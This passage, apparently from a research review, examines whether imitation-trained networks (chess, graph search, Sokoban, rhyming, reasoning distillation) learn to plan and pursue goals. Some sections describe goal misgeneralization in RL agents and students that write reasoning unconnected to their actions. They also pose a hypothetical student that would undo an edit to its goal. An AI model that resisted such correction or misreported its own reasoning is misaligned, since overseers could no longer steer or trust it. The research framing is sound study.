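The gains came almost entirely from positions where the original network had come close to choosing the right move. In 71% of the positions it got wrong, the right move was its second choice. The new training corrected about 41% of the mistakes where the network had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%. Miłosz and colleagues suspect that the training reverses some of the overrides that Sandmann and colleagues found. The results fit that explanation, but Miłosz and colleagues did not examine individual layers to check it.

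Most of the network's skill was already present after imitation, and the experiment provided no evidence that an imitator quickly becomes a different kind of player when it is rewarded for winning. But the short training and the penalty both kept the network close to where it started, so it might have learned new ways of looking ahead in a longer run.

Much of the evidence for look-ahead comes from puzzles, but a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at chess. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions, its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, but it lost 258 Elo points and scored only about a fifth of the available points against the original. Finding a forced win is a different skill from playing a whole game, in which most positions have no forced win.

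### From looking ahead to having a goal

Chess networks trained on search results can look ahead. Patching, blocking connections and probing all support this for one Leela network in difficult tactical positions, and the later work extends it to longer lines. Some evidence also points to search in the minimal sense of comparing two lines. Nobody has shown that a network uses what it finds in one line to decide which others to explore, as its teacher does. The evidence is even weaker for a clone of a separate engine. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the Stockfish student may also look ahead, because its design and strength resemble Leela's, but they did not examine it.

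It is harder to establish that these networks pursue a goal. In the knight sacrifice, the network favors the knight move partly because of what the rook will do afterwards, which is goal-directed behavior within a single position. But the same kind of network passes up wins that it has found, and the cloned Stockfish student loses much of its strength when the pieces start in a different order. This behavior looks like the result of many learned tendencies, including look-ahead, rather than a single system that consistently works toward winning.

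Maia-3 is a network trained to predict the moves of many human players, with an input that specifies the player's skill. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that raising this input shifts computation to deeper layers although the weights stay the same, and compares this with the finding that stronger human players plan further ahead. This matches the simulator view's prediction that one network can imitate both players who plan a few moves ahead and players who plan further. But all these players are trying to win, so changing the skill setting can't show whether the network would also adopt a different goal.

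## Whether networks learn to plan from solved examples in mazes, puzzles and text

Chess may be a special case. The Leela networks that look ahead also learned to predict who would win, so imitation may not be the only source of their look-ahead. Simpler puzzles help settle both questions because researchers can control exactly what the solved examples contain.

### A planning problem that cloning fails to teach

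Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained networks on a very easy planning problem. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central node and never meet. The network is given a shuffled list of connections, the starting node and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the path to the goal. Training it on correct paths is behavioral cloning, where the situation is the graph, the goal and the steps so far, and the action is the next node.

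*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives an example in which the paths are 4–8–2–7, 4–9–1–3 and 4–5–10–6, and the goal is 7. The first step is easy to find by working backward. Only 2 leads to 7, and only 8 leads to 2, so the first step from 4 must be to 8.

During training, however, the student is always given the teacher's earlier steps. To predict the step after 8, it can find the connection that starts at 8 and copy the other end, 2. The same method gives 7 after 2, without using the goal. Only the first step requires a decision. A student that guesses on that step has an average loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 there and zero on the other two. It gets 78% of the recorded steps right, but on its own it finds the right path only a third of the time. If it wrongly starts with 9, it continues to 1 and 3.

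The networks that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained behaved like this student. They fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. This was true of both a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer. When the researchers forced a random first step, the networks followed that path to its end almost every time.

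A student that planned would remove the remaining 1.10 of cloning loss, but planning is hard to learn. Suppose a network has to chain four operations and has ten candidates for each. Of the 10,000 possible chains, only one gives the right first step, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that all the others score about the same as guessing. Small adjustments to the network therefore bring no improvement until the whole chain is in place. The student could have learned parts of the chain from the later steps of the path, but it can already predict those steps with the shortcut. Frydenlund also trained networks to predict only the first step, which leaves no shortcut to learn, and they failed too.

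The networks could represent a solution. When Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the recorded paths to run from the goal to the start, even small networks trained from scratch learned the task.

This failure is compatible with the argument that predicting a planner requires planning, because the student predicts its teacher badly at the only step that matters. But it shows that cloning a planner may not produce another planner, even when the plan is simple and no habit could substitute for planning.

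### Examples that teach the first step

Small changes to the examples can make the problem learnable. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained models to find routes to nodes anywhere along a path, not only at its end. In the small graph, a route from 4 to 8 needs no working back, a route to 2 needs one step back, and a route to 7 needs two. A student can learn the easy cases first and then repeat the same operation for the harder ones. Mixing paths of different lengths helped for the same reason.

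Both changes leave the shortcut available, so a student can learn the shortcut and still learn to plan. Hiding or corrupting some of the teacher's earlier steps also worked. But all these methods became unreliable on larger graphs. Frydenlund suspects that the hard part is reconstructing a path from shuffled connections, rather than planning itself.

Another remedy is to train the student to predict more than one step at a time. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on graphs with two paths of five nodes. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they added. Training the network to predict the next two nodes at once raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples, although the network still wrote one node at a time when tested. In a simplified version, they proved that the extra prediction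 teaches the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then find the node that leads to it.

The student still learned only from recorded solutions, so those solutions contained enough information to teach planning, but training with the ordinary cloning loss had failed to extract it. Small chess clones likewise improved when they also learned to predict later moves. Networks can also solve star graphs after other changes to their training or design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy from training a network to predict its own next internal state. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports similar accuracy for models that fill in an answer in any order, but their training was unstable. The ordinary next-token model in that comparison still did no better than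 guessing.

A student can also solve the problem without working through the steps. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had a network memorize a single, very large star graph instead of reading it each time. The network learned each connection separately, along with the first step toward 75% of the goals. For the remaining goals, it chose the first step with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes.

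Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced this to how the network stored the nodes. It represented each node as a list of numbers, and nodes on the same path ended up with similar lists. The network could therefore pick the center's neighbor whose list was most similar to the goal's, which takes one comparison however long the path is. The similarity appeared even when they trained the network only on single connections, for reasons they do not fully understand. The network failed when they prevented the lists from changing.

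This is an unexpected kind of amortization. The student makes the choice a planner would make at a node it has never had to route toward, apparently without representing the steps in between. Its map is also stored in its weights, so if a connection between nodes were cut, it would presumably keep choosing the old route. A student that worked backward through a list of connections could respond to the change.

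### Working backward through trees and graphs

Networks do sometimes learn to work through the steps. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 random trees with 16 nodes each. As in the star graphs, the network received a shuffled list of connections and a goal, and learned by ordinary next-token prediction to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

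The first layer stores each connection at the position of its lower node. Each later layer can then look up the node above the current one, starting from the goal, so the network climbs one level per layer, up to five levels. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of one layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head was only passing on the identity of that node, the swap should not hurt performance. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

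For longer paths, the network also works backward from other nodes in parallel and joins the pieces. If that is not enough, it falls back on a rule of thumb that checks whether the next nodes are dead ends. This small network therefore uses both planning and habit, as the chess networks seem to.

Training probably worked on the trees but not on the stars because the trees branch in many places. The student has to make a new decision at each fork, and the forks near the goal need only one or two steps of look-ahead. Huang and colleagues provide some support for this. On trees that forked at every step, ordinary training worked better with more data and larger networks, though predicting several nodes at once usually still did better.

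This student did not need examples that showed how its teacher planned. A tree has only one path from the root to the goal, so any method of finding it would have produced the same examples. The network learned its own method, and its choice changes when the goal or the connections change. It is goal-directed in the sense used here, although it is given the goal as input.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used more general graphs, in which paths can split and rejoin, and asked the network only for the next node on a route to the goal. Randomly generated graphs rarely required looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further. They then built a training set in which rules of thumb did not help and examples were spread evenly across required look-aheads of 1 to 20 steps. A six-layer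 network trained on this set was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

Inside it, each node's position stored a set of nodes that could be reached from there. If 1 leads to 3 and 3 leads to 5, a layer can combine these facts to record that 1 leads to 5. The network does this from every node at once, so its search is broader than climbing from a single goal. Each combination can double the distance covered, so five could span 32 steps. This doubling weakens the earlier worry that a network has too few layers to look far ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps while searching a graph. Eight layers would give it 33 steps.

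A network that can represent a search may still fail to learn one. As Saparov and colleagues increased the size of the graphs, the chance of a successful training run fell to almost zero. Larger networks did not reliably need less training. A network trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could handle 13 or 14 steps, but no more. These networks were tiny by current standards, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that far larger ones might do better.

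### Planning learned from reward

Networks can also learn to plan without any solved examples. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no search procedure or explicit model of the game, but its network runs through its layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves.

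Before calling this planning, Bush and colleagues required evidence that the agent formed plans, evaluated their consequences and acted on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the board alone. Together, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent's behavior by editing the plans inside the network.

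*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and also affected them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Some parts of the network's memory each represent pushing a box in a particular direction. The connections between them encode how a push moves the box. They extend a route forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and obstacles suppress the route. This is a partial model of the game. Unlike with the world models that Richens and colleagues extracted from competent agents, there is evidence that the network uses this one to plan.

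A network can learn to plan without copying a planner, as the Sokoban agents did. Brinkmann's tree network and Saparov's graph networks learned to plan from correct answers only, with no reward, so imitation alone could have produced the chess networks' look-ahead.

We cannot conclude from this comparison which kind of training produces planning more readily, because the Sokoban networks also differed in design and task. They had a memory laid out like the board and did extra computation before each move. A fair test would be to train a network of the same design on recorded solutions to the same levels and look for the same plans.

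One of the agents' habits suggests a difference between reinforcement learning and behavioral cloning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave its network time to work out a better plan, and that training rewarded this. Cloning trains a student to match its teacher, so a student copying an expert who never hesitated would be penalized for circling, even if it needed the time. If the teacher were the circling agent, the student would learn to circle whether or not it used the time to plan.

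### Choosing the rhyme first

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that next-token prediction would also fail on stories, because a writer often has to decide on a later event before writing an earlier one. Rhyming verse poses a similar problem on a small scale, since the last word of a line constrains the words before it.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's line ended with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. The model had chosen a rhyme before writing the line, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed with it.

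Later work separates these two effects. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls choosing a rhyme early forward planning, and using that rhyme to choose the words before it backward planning. It reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning in the Qwen-3 models. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, switch to the new rhyme. But they were just as likely to produce that rhyme after the words they would have written without the replacement, so they had apparently not chosen the words in between to prepare for it.

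Planning a rhyme ahead seems to depend on model size. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes predicted the coming rhyme best from the last word of the first line and the line break after it, and this pattern emerged only as models grew. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), interventions at the line break in small open models had no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 generated lines. They strongly affected the next word, but the effect was gone six words later. These models seem to have chosen their rhymes only at the end of the line. *Planning or Improvisation?* also notes that the Anthropic researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of their poems.

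Some large language models sometimes plan a rhyme, but the evidence that they shape a whole line around it comes mainly from one model. That model is also a post-trained assistant, so the result cannot be attributed to imitation alone.

### When solved examples are enough

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) explain most of the difference between the failure on star graphs and the success on mixed graphs. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth, so that it could not learn from easier cases. The model had to name the first step without writing out any reasoning. They counted it as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than chance, even if it did not solve every graph. A small transformer reached three steps of look-ahead, and extra layers did not help. After training on the task, GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached five. GPT-5.4,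 which could only be given examples in its prompt, reached seven.

Models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shallower problems performed above chance at those depths. Models could thus carry out plans that were too long for them to discover from examples of that length. Saparov's much smaller networks handled longer look-aheads because their training examples covered the full range of difficulty.

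Solved examples are therefore most likely to teach planning when some decisions need only a little look-ahead and others need more. The examples must also include enough cases in which habits fail. Random graphs had too few of these cases because they seldom required looking more than two steps ahead. Even with suitable examples, the network needs enough layers or repeated computation to carry out the plan, and training becomes less reliable as the problems grow.

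Chess games probably meet these conditions better than star graphs do. The games contain mates in one, two and three, and a small change to the board can make a familiar pattern fail. This would help explain why chess networks learned to look ahead and why they succeed less often on longer lines of play. A record of one teacher making the same long journey many times would meet none of the conditions.

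Easy cases are much less necessary when the examples show the intermediate reasoning. Xu and colleagues' models solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates when the examples spelled out the path back from the goal.

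## Whether a student can copy the teacher's search and learning procedures

Worked solutions can teach more than bare answers because they change what the student has to predict. Besides the teacher's final choice, developers can record the calculation that led to it, such as the positions that a search examined and the order in which it examined them. If x₁ to x_L are the steps of that calculation, the loss for one example becomes

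L = −log π(x₁ | s) − log π(x₂ | s, x₁) − … − log π(a | s, x₁, …, x_L),

so training charges the student for mispredicting any step of the search, as well as the final action. The search is then part of the behavior to be copied, and no longer just one hidden mechanism that might explain the student's choices.

The teacher is in cell 4 of the corridor, and the coin is in cell 10, at the right-hand end. The teacher calculates that moving right would leave it five steps from the coin and moving left would leave it seven. A student with a habit of going right predicts the teacher's step but not these two numbers, so a record that includes them rules out the habit. But a student that measures the distance to the right-hand end gets both numbers right, so a record of the search can show how the teacher chose without showing whether its goal is the coin or the end of the corridor.

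### Search steps as training data

Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) named this method procedure cloning in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*. In their maze experiment, the teacher was breadth-first search, which spreads out one step at a time until it reaches the goal and then traces the route back. They saved a snapshot of the search after each expansion and trained the student to predict each snapshot from the previous one. To choose a move, the student predicted one snapshot after another until the route back reached its own cell, then took the move marked there.

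In unseen mazes of 32 by 32 cells, ordinary clones never reached the goal, although they nearly always succeeded in the mazes they had trained on. A procedure-cloning student, which reproduces the teacher's search and then uses it to choose a move, reached 100% accuracy after training on no more than 40 mazes. Another student predicted the search as a side task and chose its move separately, which helped in smaller mazes but not in the 32 by 32 ones. Apparently the move had to depend on the reproduced search. The successful student could also run its network as many times as a maze required, so it wasn't limited to what one forward pass can compute.

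A student can learn from only part of the teacher's search. For a set of simplified Atari games, Yang and colleagues kept only the best sequence of actions that Monte Carlo tree search had found, and trained the student to predict it backward from the final position. They then made the games randomly repeat the player's previous action 10% of the time. The student outperformed the tree search without needing a reward, but the randomness put the tree search at a disadvantage because they had not tuned it for such conditions.

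*Thought Cloning* (2023) applies the same idea to thoughts expressed in words. In a simulated world, students that copied both the teacher's actions and its artificially generated thoughts handled unfamiliar tasks better than students that copied only the actions.

### Shorter searches and new solutions

A language model can copy a much longer search by writing it out. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text records of A-star, a standard search algorithm, solving mazes and Sokoban puzzles. At each step, A-star examines the position with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an estimate of the remaining cost. Each record listed the positions with their two costs and ended with the finished plan. In more than 90% of test mazes, the student reproduced thousands of tokens (small units of text) without error. It also found the best plan more often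 than larger models trained only on plans, even though it had seen a tenth as many examples.

This student searched no more efficiently than A-star. To improve it, Lehnert and colleagues had it attempt each Sokoban training puzzle 32 times. They kept the shortest attempt that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original record, and trained the student on the results. They did this three times and called the resulting model Searchformer.

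| Student with 45 million parameters | Test puzzles solved optimally | Length of A-star's search divided by the student's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on plans only | 86.8% | – |
| Trained on A-star's searches | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| After one round on shorter successes | 93.5% | 1.06 |
| After two rounds | 93.4% | 1.18 |
| After three rounds | 93.7% | 1.34 |

Searchformer's searches were 26.8% shorter than A-star's on average. In the extra rounds, the student still trained by predicting recorded text, but the experimenters had selected recordings of short, successful searches. They had also made A-star break ties at random, so the length of its search on a given puzzle depended partly on luck. By imitating the short searches, the student presumably learned which choices tend to lead to a solution quickly.

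Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, deliberately included failed searches in the training data. Their task was Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, the player can calculate 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. There are up to 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences of operations, and a solution alone doesn't show how to find the right one. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out 500,000 searches using 12 simple strategies. About 57% of the searches reached the target.

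A model trained on these searches solved 51.27% of problems with new inputs, while a model trained on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems solved 25.73%. The searching model did slightly worse than the average of its 12 teachers and, as one might expect with that many, didn't follow any one of them closely.

Further training, either on the model's own successes or by reinforcement learning, raised accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of the training problems on which the recorded search had failed, though another of the 12 strategies might have solved some of those. They also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 strategies had solved. This is better evidence that they went beyond their teachers, but they had been trained for success as well as imitation.

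### Reasoning traces as copied search

Developers now use the same method with teachers that search in ordinary language. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that the model's outputs came to include checking and reflection. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek then used a related model, R1, to generate 800,000 examples for smaller models to imitate. Even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat models without such reasoning on mathematical benchmarks. The students also outperformed small models that DeepSeek had trained directly by reinforcement learning, so copying a way of reasoning may be easier for a small model than discovering one.

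The training examples don't all have to be correct. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reports that a student with 32 billion parameters improved substantially after training on reasoning that nobody had checked, though less than one trained on checked reasoning. Failed searches were also useful as training examples in Countdown.

The copied reasoning also affects the student's answers. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that small changes to the network's activity during reasoning could flip the final answer in distilled versions of R1. It is harder to tell whether a student that writes "wait" is really reconsidering. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts such phrases in a student model's chemistry reasoning, but uses the counts only to compare conditions, not to measure real revisions.

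*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a student coding agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used all the teacher's types of action but varied them less. Its successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns and its failed runs 19.3%, so resembling the teacher was only weakly related to success.

### When a student copies only the words

Some students learn to write as if they were searching, without actually searching. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes attempts to teach a backtracking search to models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, either by training them or by putting examples in their prompts. The puzzles included cryptarithms, in which symbols stand for unknown digits. Every model failed, and the trained students learned to announce verdicts, such as that an approach could not work, without doing the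 work that would justify them.

The A-star students probably succeeded because their traces left out much less. Lehnert and colleagues designed each trace so that the text so far was enough to predict the next token. If a trace skips the deductions between a guess and "dead end", the student has to make them all in one pass or learn to guess the outcome.

The cloning loss barely penalizes guessing. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens, of which 95 belong to stock phrases and five record decisions between two options. A student that has memorized the phrases and gives both options equal probability at every decision has an average loss of only 0.035 nats per token, though it has learned nothing about how to search.

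In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on several kinds of chess data and then applied reinforcement learning. One dataset described a Stockfish-based search in English, including lines of play, evaluations and reasons for rejecting moves. Training heavily on this dataset made the final model worse, although including small amounts in a mixture did no apparent harm. When they trained a smaller model on the same descriptions, it soon predicted 71% of the tokens with over 99.5% confidence because it had memorized the stock phrases.

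Records without prose worked better. One dataset gave only the best move, and another gave the best line of four to six plies with the resulting change in evaluation. Both led to similarly strong models after reinforcement learning, but the model first trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that had little to do with the move it then played. The model first trained on whole lines mostly wrote reasoning that matched its move. Another language model judged whether they matched, and a match does not prove that the reasoning determined the move.

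### Learning histories as examples

A teacher may also reach its goal by learning from its mistakes, and a record of its behavior can include that learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded reinforcement-learning agents from their first attempts until they performed well. They collected at least 2,000 such histories for each of their navigation environments, then trained a transformer to predict each agent's next action from its earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is behavioral cloning with a long history as the input. Because the teacher improves over time, the student has to predict the actions of a slightly better agent than the one in the history. The student's weights stay fixed after training, so it can improve only by using the record of its own attempts.

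In Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal on a grid of 81 squares. When the goal was in a new place, a student trained on its teachers' learning histories improved from episode to episode and needed less experience than the teachers had. It became nearly optimal only if its input included two to four episodes of history. A student trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore. In a gambling task with ten arms, the odd-numbered arms were usually better during training. When the even-numbered arms were usually better instead, the student trained on learning histories still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied.

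The training data helps explain the student's speed. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the teacher's history, so the teacher appeared to learn faster than it did.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* argues that a very simple rule could explain the Dark Room results: the student returns to where an earlier episode ended if it ended in a reward, and otherwise wanders about. The tasks differ only in the goal's location, so one success reveals everything the student needs to know. The rule also explains why the student trained on expert episodes failed. Those episodes always end in a reward, so this student never saw what to do without one. According to the essay, it would have been much more impressive, and strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer, if a student trained in Dark Room had learned to collect keys and unlock boxes.

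That criticism seems fair. A student that goes back to the rewarded square has learned something about pursuing an outcome, but it hasn't gained a general ability to learn. The method also needs large, carefully chosen datasets and can be unstable to train, according to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024). *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) says the method has been restricted to simple, short tasks because transformers need a lot of computation to process long histories, and proposes another network design.

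### Whether imitation can teach continual learning

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation cannot, in practice, teach a model to keep learning as its teacher does. Byrnes meant learning that builds new understanding, as when a teenager spends 20 years becoming an expert, rather than just keeping track of new facts.

Suppose a transformer is shown another network learning an Atari game over a million steps. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could identify the learning algorithm and continue running it. A real transformer's weights are fixed after training, so its activations would have to reproduce what the teacher achieved through successive weight changes, each building on the last. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of such steps lead is to run them. A model might imitate a few steps of learning, or how a person behaves before and after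 a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning in between.

One commenter replied that a language model can write notes to itself, so its learning need not fit into one forward pass. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment, which neither of them had actually run, about a model that has never encountered linear algebra. He argued that putting textbooks in its prompt would not help, because the model would have to work out every unfamiliar concept again each time it produced a word, and its own notes would have the same problem. The commenter thought a model might learn to write explanations that its early layers could absorb quickly, and that automating AI research might not require so many new concepts.

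Other commenters blamed the transformer's design rather than imitation. They argued that a network that constantly rewrites a very large memory could in principle store another system's changing weights there. Byrnes agreed but doubted that training would find this solution. In another exchange, he accepted that imitation could in principle select the teacher's learning algorithm from a family of algorithms that designers had already written. Such a student would keep changing its weights while in use, so imitation would determine how it learned without reproducing all the learning in advance.

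Byrnes was unconvinced by the experiments that commenters cited, including later work on algorithm distillation, because the students could have succeeded by learning the teacher's solution rather than learning how to learn. For example, someone who has watched a friend work out how to win a game can win it quickly without having become a better learner. Byrnes suggested training the student on a record that ends while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the student goes on to perform better than the teacher does anywhere in that record.

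One commenter reported that a network trained to imitate 50 steps of a gambling algorithm kept learning successfully up to step 100. The student that Lampinen and colleagues trained also learned, by copying a teacher's experiments, to discover new causes. So imitation can teach some learning procedures, but these are short and need little more than a record of results. These examples do not test Byrnes's claim about knowledge that builds on itself over millions of steps.

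This limit affects how persistently a student can pursue a goal. When familiar methods stop working, a teacher that keeps learning may develop new ones, while a student with fixed weights is limited to the methods it can already carry out.

### Whether a copied search wants its result

Yang and colleagues say that procedure cloning teaches a student "how and why" to act. The student can learn from the search that each move is chosen because it leads to the goal, but not why to seek that goal. In their mazes, the input includes the goal's location, and the student looks for a route to whichever cell is marked as the goal.

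A student that runs A-star and sends its plan to a robot is still goal-directed, since the robot will take another route if we block a passage. But the goal may last only as long as the text that specifies it. We could test this by interrupting the search and changing the target from the coin to the exit throughout the text. A student that only continues searches would plan a route to the exit, while a student with its own lasting goal of reaching the coin would have a reason to change the target back if it noticed the edit. None of these experiments included such a test.

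Failed searches could also help distinguish imitation from pursuit of the answer. A perfect imitator of the Countdown strategies would stop where they stopped, even if a few more steps would have reached the target, whereas a student pursuing the answer would continue if it could. The model that Gandhi and colleagues trained solved slightly fewer problems than its teachers and improved when further training favored correct answers, as we would expect of an imitator. But it also made about two arithmetic errors per search, so it may have lacked the skill to do better.

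The search a student writes out may not control what it does. The chess model that started from single moves played well, although its written reasoning often had little connection to the moves it chose. If we changed the goal in that reasoning, the model might play the same way.

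## What the student pursues when goal and habit come apart

A student's written reasoning may not control its actions, so we can test what it pursues by changing the situation and watching what it does. Suppose a teacher always fetches a mug from the left-hand shelf, and a robot learns to imitate the teacher. During training, seeking the mug and reaching for the left-hand shelf produce the same movements. If we move the mug to the right-hand shelf, we can see whether the robot goes to the mug or still reaches for the left-hand shelf.

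The robot might fetch the mug from its new place, as the teacher would. It might go to the left-hand shelf, steer around a chair left in its way, and bring back whatever it finds there. It would then be competently pursuing a stand-in goal. It might repeat the recorded arm movements and close its gripper on empty air. Or it might break down, for example by freezing or waving its arm about.

As in the corridor, we need an obstacle to tell whether the robot is pursuing a stand-in goal or only repeating its movements. If it is only repeating them, it will bump into the chair. If its behavior breaks down, it may lack skill, so we learn little about its goal.

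### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a system's behavior is. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's behavior by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

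This requires a model of how a goal-seeker with limited skill behaves. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that still achieves a given average utility. For a single choice, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected utility. If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. Write π_β for this policy and k for the number of available actions. The score of a policy π is then

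MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions and the average over the situations and actions that π produces.

In a simplified version of the coin corridor, an agent starts in cell 5, chooses a direction once, and walks until it reaches the end. Reaching the coin is worth 1 and missing it 0. An agent that always goes toward the coin is perfectly predictable if we assume a very large β, so its score is 0 − log(1/2), or about 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions. An agent that goes the right way 80% of the time scores 0.19.

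| Position of the coin | Planner seeking the coin | "Go right" habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always at the right-hand end, as in training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| At the right-hand end in 90% of runs | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| At either end equally often | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always at the left-hand end | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the training situations, a perfect clone scores the same as its teacher on any goal, so only situations unlike those in training can reveal a difference between them.

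The habit scores high in the last row because it always misses the coin, and if β is negative, that is as predictable as always reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such policies a negative score instead. Placing the coin at random avoids the problem.

We also have to propose the right goal. If we award utility for reaching the right-hand end, the habit scores 0.69 in every row, the same as a planner that seeks that end. We could tell them apart by blocking the corridor and opening the tunnel in half the runs, which would reduce the habit's score to 0 and leave the planner's unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that a true goal would keep predicting behavior when the situation changes, while a spurious one might not.

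### When agents trained on reward pursue the wrong goal

Most experiments that separate goal from habit use reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin are the standard example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of what they were running toward, using levels where the agent could pass through the wall at the end. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so it was not seeking the wall.

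Moving right is close to a habit, although the agent had to get past enemies and obstacles. A maze experiment provides clearer evidence of a stand-in goal. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Every maze had a different layout, so no fixed sequence of moves could have taken the agent there every time.

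In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and opening a chest used up a key. They trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though they needed only half of them. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

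Agents in CoinRun ignored the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that a few unusual levels may not be enough. If the intended goal and a stand-in goal conflict in only 2% of levels, an agent that always follows the stand-in loses at most 2% of the possible reward, so imperfect training may still produce such an agent. The paper's remedy is to keep choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Agents trained this way were less likely to pursue the wrong goal.

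Cloning could penalize the same mistake more heavily. If a student gives the teacher's choice only a 1% probability in 2% of the recorded situations, this adds about 0.09 to an average loss that might otherwise be close to zero.

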